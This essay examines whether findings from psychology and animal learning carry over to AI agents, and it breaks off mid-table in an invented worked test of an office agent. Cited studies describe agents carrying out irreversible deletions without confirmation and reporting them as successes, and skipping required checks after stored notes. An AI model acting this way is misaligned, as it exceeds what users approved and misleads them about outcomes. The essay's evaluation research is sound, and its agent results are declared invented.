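The same learner can produce different curves, depending on how often each situation occurs. If there are ten equally common situations, the share of what the learner meets that is still unmastered after t trials is 0.9^t, an exponential curve that halves about every seven trials. If there are many situations and the k-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/k², the curve approaches a power law. About 7% is then unmastered after 100 trials, and halving that takes another 300.

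Averaging over learners with different exponential rates can also produce a power law, by the same mathematics as the long-tailed gradient above. A single network can produce one too, if some components of its error shrink much faster than others during training. Novikov concludes that nobody can infer a learning system's internal structure from its learning curve, and that trying to do so is a methodological mistake.

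The reasoning about how different causes can produce the same shape of curve also applies to generalisation gradients, but this result does not apply to them directly. It concerns practice rather than distance, and mastering one situation in Novikov's model has no effect on any other, so the model leaves out generalisation.

The conclusion is also a little too strong. Novikov proves that performance in the model can fall only if the learner forgets or the mix of situations changes, so a falling curve in the model shows that at least one of these has happened. Similarly, a clearly straight or round-topped gradient in psychological space would rule out Shepard's exponential formula for the agent tested, though an exponential gradient would leave many explanations open.

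If the environment can shape a curve, two learners may share it because their environments were similar. Shepard thought much the same about natural selection. If similar environments explain the shared curve, we should expect both learners to show other results that depend on the environment, but not those that depend on how a brain or a network learns. With agents, a tester can check this explanation by changing the training environment and seeing whether the curve changes. Novikov points out that psychologists never had the opportunity to experiment in this way on learners of known structure.

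### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Researchers have already looked for one psychological law in artificial agents, although it concerns ability rather than generalisation. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call these positive correlations the positive manifold. They summarise them with a general factor, g, the single score that accounts for the most variation across the tests. Spearman later found that the correlations averaged 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. The claim that g accounts for less of the variation among more able people became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

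Whether this law holds for agents matters for testing. When tasks correlate strongly, performance on a few of them predicts performance on the rest. If the law held, a short test would predict performance on other tasks less well as agents improved.

Evidence for the law is mixed even in people. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, divided by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component explained 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found a difference in the same direction among British twins aged 7, 9 and 10, but it was mostly not statistically significant. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) report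 in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* that little more than half of the studies in a meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

Other causes can produce the same pattern. Korneev and colleagues simulated three sets of test scores with similar correlations. Only one set contained a real effect, and a modern statistical method could not clearly identify which. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) produced the pattern in a simulation where something like illness or low motivation disturbed people's scores to different degrees.

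In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019), Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in 23 programs from a 2015 general video-game playing competition. Each program made five attempts at each of 245 tasks, which were five levels in each of 49 games. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106. When he sorted the programs by ability and compared overlapping groups, the correlations neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. When he gave the more able groups the harder tasks, as judged by how often programs failed them, the correlations rose slightly in some comparisons, whereas Spearman's law predicts that they fall as ability increases.

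The second experiment used 400 small, randomly generated programs. Each moved along a row of 21 cells containing zeros and ones and could change the cell it occupied, while a fixed rule kept rewriting the row. Each of the 256 tasks used a different rule, and the reward was higher when the program had more ones around it. The average correlation was 0.125, but programs that kept writing ones did well under many rules. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the reward in half of the tasks and let a new set of 256 programs observe the reward. The correlation fell to 0.004. When difficulty was again matched to ability, the correlation rose very slightly among the more able programs.

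Spearman's law did not appear in either experiment, but Hernández-Orallo does not claim to have established the reverse. The result is weaker evidence against the argument by analogy than it may seem, because these agents barely had a positive manifold, so there was little general factor to weaken. Hernández-Orallo also notes that the agents may have been too limited for any saturation to begin.

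Language models are a fairer test because their abilities correlate strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation. But the evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) found that abilities correlated more strongly in larger models, but it compared groups of only two or three models.

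*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a change in the other direction. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component explained 92% of the variation across five benchmarks. Among seven released in the next six months, it explained 77%, while the average score rose from 59% to 80%. This resembles Spearman's law, but Krakauer attributes the change to developers beginning to specialise their models in different ways. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary less, which can weaken correlations. Seven models per generation are too few to distinguish these explanations from each other or from chance.

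Even a close match with Spearman's figures would therefore not have shown that the pattern has the same cause in models as in people. Krakauer's work raises the same doubt about the positive manifold. Part of the general factor arises because later models are better at everything, and this has no obvious counterpart among people who take a test in the same year. Across all 19 models with complete scores, removing the trend over time reduced the factor's share from 90% to 77%.

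### Comparing mechanisms

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a chemical that harms rats will harm people. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines it in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with research on language models in mind. The easiest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, since someone who knows nothing about either system knows of no differences between them. The objection would clearly apply to assuming that peak shift carries over to a new kind of agent because nobody has found a reason why it should not.

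The alternative is to establish that the two systems work alike in the relevant respects. This leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats are a good model for a chemical's effects on people, researchers seem to need to know already how the chemical affects people, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the model, then compare the model with the target only at stages where an important difference is likely. They do not need to know the whole process in the target.

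The main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause liver cancer in rats but did not in experiments with mice, and nobody can ethically feed them to people to find out which animal is the better guide. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and people do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as the rats. The rat was therefore the better model, but comparing only the first phase would not have shown this.

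A shared gradient is rather like the shared first phase. A tester could decide whether to expect peak shift in an agent by checking for the stages that the later theories propose. Neighbouring hues should activate overlapping parts of the network, which the tester can check by recording activations. Learning should depend on the difference between the expected and the actual reward. Such learning would produce blocking, which Brown and Young's agents showed. Finally, the agent's preference for a box should increase with the value it has learned for that box's features.

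Blocking is probably better evidence for peak shift than an exponential curve is, because fewer kinds of learner should show it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent learns in the way these theories describe. If 90% of agents that learn this way have an exponential curve, but so do 60% of other agents, finding the curve raises the probability only to 60%. If 90% of agents that learn this way show blocking, but only 20% of other agents do, finding blocking raises the probability to 82%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but a pattern that many mechanisms can produce is weak evidence for any one of them.

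The circle is also less of an obstacle with artificial agents than with people. A tester can copy an agent, train the copy on a rewarded and an unrewarded hue, and see whether the peak moves. When this is possible, the tester has little reason to rely on pigeons. Extrapolation matters when a direct test would be dangerous or impossible, for example when a developer wants to know how an agent will behave with real control of a power grid, or how a model that nobody has trained yet will behave. In those cases, findings from other artificial agents need the same justification as findings from animals, because a small agent in a simulated hallway may resemble a large language model no more closely than a mouse resembles a person.

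Some philosophers doubt that comparisons of mechanism can usually give biologists what they want from them. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks distinguish two uses of animal models. Hypothetical models suggest ideas about people for researchers to investigate, while causal models are supposed to show what causes what in people. LaFollette and Shanks accept the first use but argue that animals are probably unsuitable for the second. Their article *Chaos theory* cites toxicologists' own reports that different species often react very differently to the same chemical. *Evaluating animal models* calls the division between hypothetical and causal models flawed and proposes one based on what researchers actually do with animals, but agrees that the worry about extrapolation remains.

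Their scepticism may be too broad, since the aflatoxin research did give a reason to prefer rats to mice. The case for caution is stronger for artificial agents, though. Rats and people inherited much of their biochemistry from common ancestors, which gives biologists some reason to expect shared mechanisms in advance. Pigeons and neural networks have no common ancestor. Engineers did borrow some ideas from the study of animal learning, but a tester has to check whether a particular borrowed idea produces a particular finding.

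### Predicting without a shared cause

A tester can still use a regularity whose cause is unknown. Suppose we measure the average gradient of a large group of agents, find that 61% fetch a box one unit from the training hue, and then train 100 more agents in the same way. If each of them makes one attempt, we should expect about 61 to fetch the box, and the number will usually lie between 51 and 71. This is true whether every agent follows Shepard's law or every agent has its own cut-off. The cause matters only for other kinds of questions, such as what one agent will do ten times in a row or how the group will respond to new training.

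Developers already rely on such regularities. As Novikov describes, a neural network's error falls as a power law with its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, over a very wide range. Theorists have proposed at least four mechanisms for these scaling laws. An engineer can use the laws to divide a budget between a larger model and more data without deciding which mechanism is responsible.

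A regularity deserves confidence only within the range where somebody has tested it. That range includes the training method, the type of network and the kind of change between training and test, as well as the distances on the horizontal axis. Krakauer's general factor weakened within about a year, when developers changed how they built their models. In emergent misalignment, distance from the training data helped to predict the effects of changing the subject but not those of rewording a question. A tester who knows why a regularity holds is more likely to foresee where it will stop holding.

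An imported law can also be useful before anyone has confirmed it in agents. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes using analogies heuristically, to find ideas worth pursuing, from using them to justify conclusions. Research on animals is a rich source of such ideas. Without it, few people would think to check whether an agent prefers a box it has never seen to the one it was rewarded for fetching.

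A simple test for peak shift is to reward an agent for fetching a yellow box but not an orange one, then let it choose between the yellow box and a slightly greener one. If the agent consistently prefers the greener box, this is evidence of peak shift in that agent, whatever the shape of its gradient. If it prefers the yellow box, the developer has avoided relying on a false prediction, and the test has used only a little computing time.

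## Tests made for people and animals, given to artificial agents

A direct test for peak shift answers one narrow question about one agent. Existing tests from psychologists and examiners appear to offer much more information for the same effort. Developers have given many of them to language models, including university entrance exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires.

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because people's abilities and habits vary together in familiar ways. Someone who passes a calculus exam can almost certainly add, so the exam needn't test addition. The correlations Spearman found between mental tests are part of this pattern, as is the order in which people usually learn things. The same score supports the same predictions about an artificial agent only if the agent's abilities and habits vary together in a similar way.

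Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, but this doesn't mean we can use human results to predict one score from another. Suppose three models solve 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of reasoning problems, and 5%, 10% and 15% of a set of simple counting problems. The two scores correlate perfectly, but anyone who used human results to predict the third model's counting score from its reasoning score would guess far too high. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a real case. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and programming. Models released since then may do better, but we would not expect a person who reasons so well to fail at counting.

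A human examiner's grading of questions from easy to hard may be a poor guide to which ones a model can answer. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models' average accuracy on French trivia fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. Five French speakers were then tested on the topics where models had scored highest and lowest. On the topics where models had scored lowest, people's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, but the models stayed close to guessing at every level. Five people are a very small sample, and choosing topics on which models did badly was bound to lower the models' scores.

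### Equal scores with different meanings

Psychologists have a formal way to ask whether a test works alike in two populations. They often describe the answer to item i of a test as

X_i = a_i + l_i·T + e_i,

where T is the trait that the test is supposed to measure, a_i is the expected answer when T is zero, and e_i is random error. The number l_i is the item's loading, which shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait.

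A test has measurement invariance if a person and an agent with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer. Formally, F(X | T, g) = F(X | T), where F is the distribution of the answers X, T is the trait and g is the group. In the equation above, this requires equal values of a_i and l_i and equally distributed errors. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

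Suppose a questionnaire about caution has 20 items with answers from 1 to 5. We scale caution so that people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected answer at 0 is 3 for both people and agents, and the error on each item has a standard deviation of 1. The loadings are 0.5 for people and 0.1 for agents. One person and one agent each average 3.2 across the items.

| | Person | Agent |
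|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Loading of each item | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimated caution | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.45 | 2.2 |

We estimate caution by subtracting 3 from the average answer and dividing by the loading. Averaging 20 items reduces the error in the answer to about 0.22, and dividing that by the loading gives the error in the estimate. The person is probably a little more cautious than average. The agent seems far more cautious than the average person, but the error in its estimate is so large that it could easily be less cautious.

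Comparing group averages cannot reveal this problem. If the average caution is zero in both groups, the average answer is 3 in both, whatever the loadings. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) criticises studies that treat similar averages as evidence of a human-like personality. People's average scores on a common five-point personality questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model can score close to them without having a personality. Some of the questionnaire's items are worded in the opposite direction and scored in reverse. A model that always chooses "agree a little" gets 4 points on each regular item and 2 on each reversed one. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the human range.

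### A personality questionnaire taken 100 times

Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with one item from this questionnaire, on which respondents rate how inventive they are. The item is meant to measure open-mindedness, and its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. The loading was 0.25 when the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, with some randomness in its choice of words.

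These loadings are standardised, so squaring them gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. If a person's answer is two standard deviations above average, our best estimate puts their open-mindedness 1.2 standard deviations above average. For a run of GPT-4, the same calculation gives only 0.5. GPT-4's answers to this item depended almost as much on neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24, so it's doubtful that the item picks out open-mindedness at all.

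However, the 470 people differed in genes, upbringing and experience, while the 100 runs of GPT-4 used the same network and differed only by chance. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, the small differences between sittings might not follow the five human personality traits either. The result is good evidence against treating runs of GPT-4 like members of a human population, but it can't show whether GPT-4 as a whole differs from other models in some stable, personality-like way.

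Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a model should count as an individual or a population. They also report that other ways of creating variation, such as giving the model different personas, did not produce measurement invariance.

This problem can affect even comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a ten-point improvement in law counts almost six times as much as one in chemistry, although nobody has shown that skill in law is a better sign of general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to interpreting the scores as measurements of a trait.

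A developer might reply that the aim is to predict which models will behave badly, not to compare models with people. If questionnaire scores can do this, they are useful even if they measure something quite different in models. That defence is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the scores predict behaviour.

### Checking questionnaires against behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They treated each model as an individual and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task.

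To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, then counted stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The racism score was the difference in average prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, measured by an index of seven factors such as income and unemployment. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured values such as fairness or respect for authority.

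The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models changed their answers no more than people did. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make almost no difference, greatly changed some models' answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items after the reversal, compared with 91% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

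The scores also correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models that valued fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Even so, a researcher who had only these results might have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

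The tests failed when Jung and colleagues compared the scores with behaviour in 16 of the models. They excluded the other model, Centaur, because it did not follow the task instructions well enough. The correlations were weakly positive or negative for all three subjects. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in a more prejudiced way.

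The clearest example comes from the racism results, where the gap between the neighbourhoods that Qwen 2.5 models recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with model size.

| Model | Gap in neighbourhood index |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.21 |

Jung and colleagues observe that larger models within a family tended to show more of this bias despite scoring lower on the questionnaire. A developer who chose the model with the lowest questionnaire score could easily have picked one of the most biased.

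One possible reason is that safety training makes models reject blunt statements about women or Black people, but has less effect on how they respond to an ordinary request for a letter or a place to live. Another is that small models may have too little information about the neighbourhoods to favour anyone, so Gemma 3 1B's gap of only 0.01 does not necessarily mean that it was unbiased. If larger models have both more safety training and more local knowledge, the negative correlation could appear even if the two tests do not measure a shared underlying attitude.

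The sexism results are less convincing. The models' scores on the letters ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, while repeated runs of the same model often differed by about 0.1, so chance must have affected the ranking. The list of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Letters about women will therefore score higher for purely grammatical reasons, since "her" is the equivalent of both "him" and "his". No people did any of the three tasks in this study. The claim that the questionnaires predict human behaviour comes from earlier research, such as evidence that people with high sexism scores judge female job applicants more harshly.

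Despite these objections, a developer who has a realistic task can use it instead of the questionnaire. Jung and colleagues needed only one such task for each subject to find that the scores were a poor guide.

### What people expect after one answer

People make a similar mistake outside formal tests when they see a model answer one question and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of such guesses, about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly and could revise the estimate.

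For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The changes they did make followed fairly consistent patterns, and a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would lead to one. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People seem to reason that failure on an easy question makes failure on a hard one more likely, while success on an easy question is little evidence either way.

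This reasoning can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both gives the first model only arithmetic problems and the second an equal number of problems from all three subjects. The first model gets every problem right and the second gets a third wrong, although it can do everything the first can.

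Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best of eight models. When they penalised mistakes heavily, it came last. But the differences under the heavy penalty were tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. The calculation also used the small language model's predictions of people's estimates instead of the estimates themselves. The general argument is sound, but these results are weak evidence that larger models were worse in high-stakes use.

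The nearly 19,000 judgments in the research all concerned models, although MIT's news article about it, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), gives the impression that they also compared people with models. That comparison comes from a small side study with two kinds of question, school chemistry and logic puzzles. Fifteen people supplied the human answers, and the researchers compared expectations with results on 585 pairs of questions.

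People's answers matched participants' confident expectations more often than models' answers did, whether participants expected a right answer or a wrong one. Participants knew that the answers came from either people or AI systems but not which was which, so the difference can't be due to a special attitude towards machines. It suggests that one answer reveals more about what a person knows than about what a model knows, at least for these questions and the models of 2024. In the article, Rambachan attributes the difference to models' lack of human patterns of expertise.

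Mancoridis, Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal all the usual misunderstandings.

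A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that the test's designers did not anticipate. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with words that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that those words didn't rhyme. In a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, compared with 50% for guessing, and they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

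The researchers treat a correct definition as a sign that a person understands, which somewhat overestimates people, since students can memorise definitions they cannot apply. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

Mancoridis and colleagues say in their summary that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, but their own definitions require less. If models and people share the same possible misunderstandings, an exam that catches all of them in people will also catch all of them in models. But the exam would also work if models' misunderstandings were entirely different, provided that each one led to at least one wrong answer. Examiners could therefore study how models go wrong and add questions that expose those mistakes.

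Current models give inconsistent answers to questions that seem easy to people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question is about a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground without steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

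Simple arithmetic explains part of this fall. If an agent is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and fifty in a row only 22% of the time. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. But a developer takes a real risk by assuming from one correct answer, as we might with a person, that the agent will always get that kind of question right.

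A wrong answer can be misleading too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on reworded school mathematics problems. The median model gave a wrong answer to at least one new wording of 18% of the problems it had solved, and a right answer to at least one new wording of 64% of those it had failed. A single question is therefore a poor test of whether a model has an ability, and several versions of it are better.

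### Tests that don't depend on a human population

Hernández-Orallo, who looked for Spearman's law in game-playing programs, has long argued that researchers can measure very different minds on a common scale. In 2014, he and two colleagues proposed universal psychometrics, the study of how to measure the abilities of people, animals and machines. Designers of human tests usually judge an item's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, but universal psychometrics would calculate it from the task itself. In an early example called the C-test, test-takers continue a series of letters, and the difficulty of each series depends on the length and running time of the simplest program that generates it.

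This removes the need for a representative sample of people or language models, which nobody knows how to define. But even on a common scale, the order of difficulty may differ between agents. A short program can count the separate regions in a simple image, yet none of the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* solved more than two out of five such problems.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) adapts the C-test by using a language model as the reference point in place of human test-takers. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 of the 107 valid items were certified, compared with only 32 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The resulting test therefore depends on which model the researchers choose.

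Research on animals offers a more concrete alternative to human tests, because animals can't read instructions or answer questionnaires. In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues released Animal-AI, a simulated arena where an agent looks for food among walls, ramps and tunnels. Many of its tasks come from experiments on animals. In one, food disappears behind a wall, and the agent has to act as though the food were still there. In another, the agent has to move away from visible food to get around a barrier.

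In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 artificial agents with 52 children aged six to ten in this arena. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at finding hidden food. Both did poorly on tasks that required tools. In 2024, another group connected language models to the arena. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

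An agent's scores on each type of Animal-AI task are more useful than its total score. If an agent navigates well but can't find hidden food, poor steering probably isn't the reason. The tasks still need validation, because an agent might find the food by always going to the last place it saw something green. Testers can check for this habit, as animal researchers would, by adding a version where it would fail because the food must have moved since the agent last saw it.

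The developmental psychologist Michael Frank made a similar case for borrowing from research on children in a 2023 article about language models. Infants can't explain their answers, and they may fail a task because they misunderstand it or can't control their movements. Developmental psychologists therefore simplify tasks, use unfamiliar materials and compare the main task with control tasks that make the same demands. These precautions also help with a model that may have read the standard version of a test or may fail because of the test's format.

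The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has also urged AI researchers to learn from work on infants and animals. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. The horse was responding to tiny movements that people made without realising it.

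In another example, infants watched a shape try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and afterwards most of the infants reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. Other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, infants preferred the character that had pushed it down. A simpler preference for bouncing could therefore explain the original result.

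Frank and Mitchell recommend borrowing methods, while Sühr and colleagues object to borrowing finished tests, so they disagree less than it might appear. Sühr and colleagues themselves suggest that AI researchers could adapt the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Jung and colleagues want tests for models to stay based on psychological theory but to measure behaviour in realistic tasks.

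Developers can also run a check on artificial agents that psychologists can rarely run on people. Sühr and colleagues adopt a common definition under which a test measures a trait only if changes in the trait cause changes in the score. Researchers studying people usually have to look for natural differences in the trait, but a developer could finetune one copy of a model to write more biased reference letters and another to write fairer ones, then give both the sexism questionnaire. If the letters changed a great deal and the scores stayed the same, the developer would know that the questionnaire does not measure this bias in that model. If the scores changed too, the developer would still have to check that they also change when other kinds of training alter the bias.

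## A worked example of an agent test built on the gradient method

Copies of a finetuned model are also useful for measuring generalisation. The example in this section is an imaginary office assistant, a language-model agent that manages files, calendars, customer records and payments. Its developer has finetuned it to ask the user before permanently deleting a file from a shared folder, and wants to know whether it will also ask before other irreversible actions. All the agent's results are invented too, but the difficulties in testing it come from real experiments.

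### Defining the response

Scoring only whether the agent completes its task would give credit to an agent that pays the wrong supplier without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of cases in which an agent should hold back, describes an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The agent did not ask for confirmation and reported the outcome as a success.

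A run therefore scores 1 if the agent asks permission for the irreversible action and waits, and 0 otherwise. Asking "Which of the two reports do you mean?" scores 0, because the agent is requesting a fact rather than permission. Pochampally (2026) separates these two kinds of question in *DelegationBench*, a benchmark of 156 scenarios, because they need different remedies.

The agent also has to act during the test rather than only describe what it would do. All ten models in Pochampally's experiments asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged an action described to them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a tester who relied on written judgments could badly overestimate how often an agent asks. The rate at which one model chose to act also varied by 52.5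 percentage points across five equivalent formats of the question. Our tester therefore uses the same tools, harness and message format for every probe.

### Varying one feature

The test varies the kind of action. The training stimulus is deleting a shared file. The probes are all permanent actions: deleting a page from the team's wiki, deleting entries from a shared calendar, deleting a customer's record and paying a supplier. In every scenario, the user's request implies the action without explicitly approving it, a mistake would do about the same amount of harm, and the agent needs the same number of steps.

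The tester also checks that the kind of action is a neutral feature. They train fresh copies of the model, each to ask before a different one of the five actions, and compare how quickly the copies learn.

Scenarios that differ in only one respect are hard to write. Pochampally's benchmark has 24 pairs that should differ only in what is at stake or in whether the action can be undone. A review found that 13 of them also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the faulty pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 100. Few pairs remained, so the new figures are rough.

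Each action also needs a reversible version, such as moving the file to a bin from which anyone can restore it for 30 days. An agent that asks before doing anything would produce a high, flat curve, but testers could identify it because it would also ask before the reversible actions.

### Setting the distances

The tester measures the distances independently of the rate of asking, because otherwise the result would be circular. Forty people who know nothing about the agent rate the similarity of 30 office actions, which form 435 pairs, and multidimensional scaling turns their ratings into a map. With only five actions, the ratings would not constrain the points' positions enough. The tester then picks the five actions above from the map, where they lie roughly on a line at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from deleting a shared file.

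Human ratings suit a developer who wants to know whether the agent's caution extends as far as users would expect. These ratings may not match distances in the agent's own psychological space, so a poor fit to them would not refute Shepard's law. Activations recorded before the finetuning might be closer to the agent's own space, but the tester would need access to the weights and would have to choose a layer. With either source, the tester has to record the distances before running the first probe.

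### Running the probes

The tester can measure generalisation only if the finetuning taught the agent to ask. The agent asks in 48 of 50 runs on shared files it has never seen, while a copy saved before the finetuning asks in 2. The older copy asks before each of the other four actions in at most 3 of 50 runs, so the tester can attribute any asking above that rate to the training.

A flat curve could mean that the agent doesn't distinguish the probes, so the tester asks it in separate conversations what each tool does and whether anyone can undo its effects. The agent answers correctly almost every time, for payments as well as deletions. That rules out simple ignorance, though the agent may still fail to use this knowledge when it acts.

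Each run starts with the same weights, a new conversation and an empty memory, and it ends as soon as the agent asks or acts. The user never replies, because a reply can greatly change later behaviour. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent usually saved a note about this. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of these sessions, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both did so less than 1% of the time.

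The notes came only from coding tasks but affected the agent's behaviour on everyday tasks about as much as on coding tasks. One remark can therefore create a habit of not asking that extends to very different tasks. A tester who thanked the agent for asking, or complained about it, might be retraining it between probes.

The probes run in random order. The agent keeps nothing from one run to the next, but the company that hosts the model may update it during the test, or the scorers may become stricter. With a random order, such changes affect all distances about equally.

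At each distance, the tester writes ten scenarios and runs each five times. Five runs of a single scenario are too few to estimate precisely how often the agent asks. If it asked in one of the five, the 95% interval for its true rate of asking would be about 4% to 62%.

Finally, the tester finetunes a second copy of the agent to ask before paying suppliers, then tests it on tasks involving shared files. The agent's caution may spread further between payments and files in one direction than in the other, as learning about panel lengths did in Kosaki and Pearce's rats.

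### Fitting the curve

The copy trained on shared files gives these results.

| Distance | Action | Asks, out of 50 runs | Asks before the reversible twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deleting a shared file | 48 | 3 |
| 1 | Deleting a wiki page | 45 | 3 |
| 2 | Deleting calendar entries | 41 | 2 |
| 3 | Deleting a customer's record | 38 | 2 |
| 4 | Paying a supplier | 12 | 1 |

A tester who trusted Shepard's law might have measured only distances 0 and 3, where the rates are 96% and 76%. The constant k is then −ln(0.76/0.96)/3, or about 0.078, and the predicted rate at distance 4 is

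0.96 · e^(−0.078 × 4) ≈ 0.70.

The observed rate is 24%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%. The prediction is also uncertain, because it comes from two sets of only 50 runs, but the lower end of its interval is about 57%.

These intervals are calculated as if all runs were independent, although five runs of the same scenario are likely to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, 50 runs contain about as much information as 23 independent ones. The intervals then widen, to an upper limit of 44% for the observed rate and a lower limit of 52% for the prediction, but they still don't overlap.

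Another curve might have done better, so the tester fits three curves to the rates at distances 0 and 3 and holds out the other probes.

| Distance | Observed | Exponential | Straight line | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
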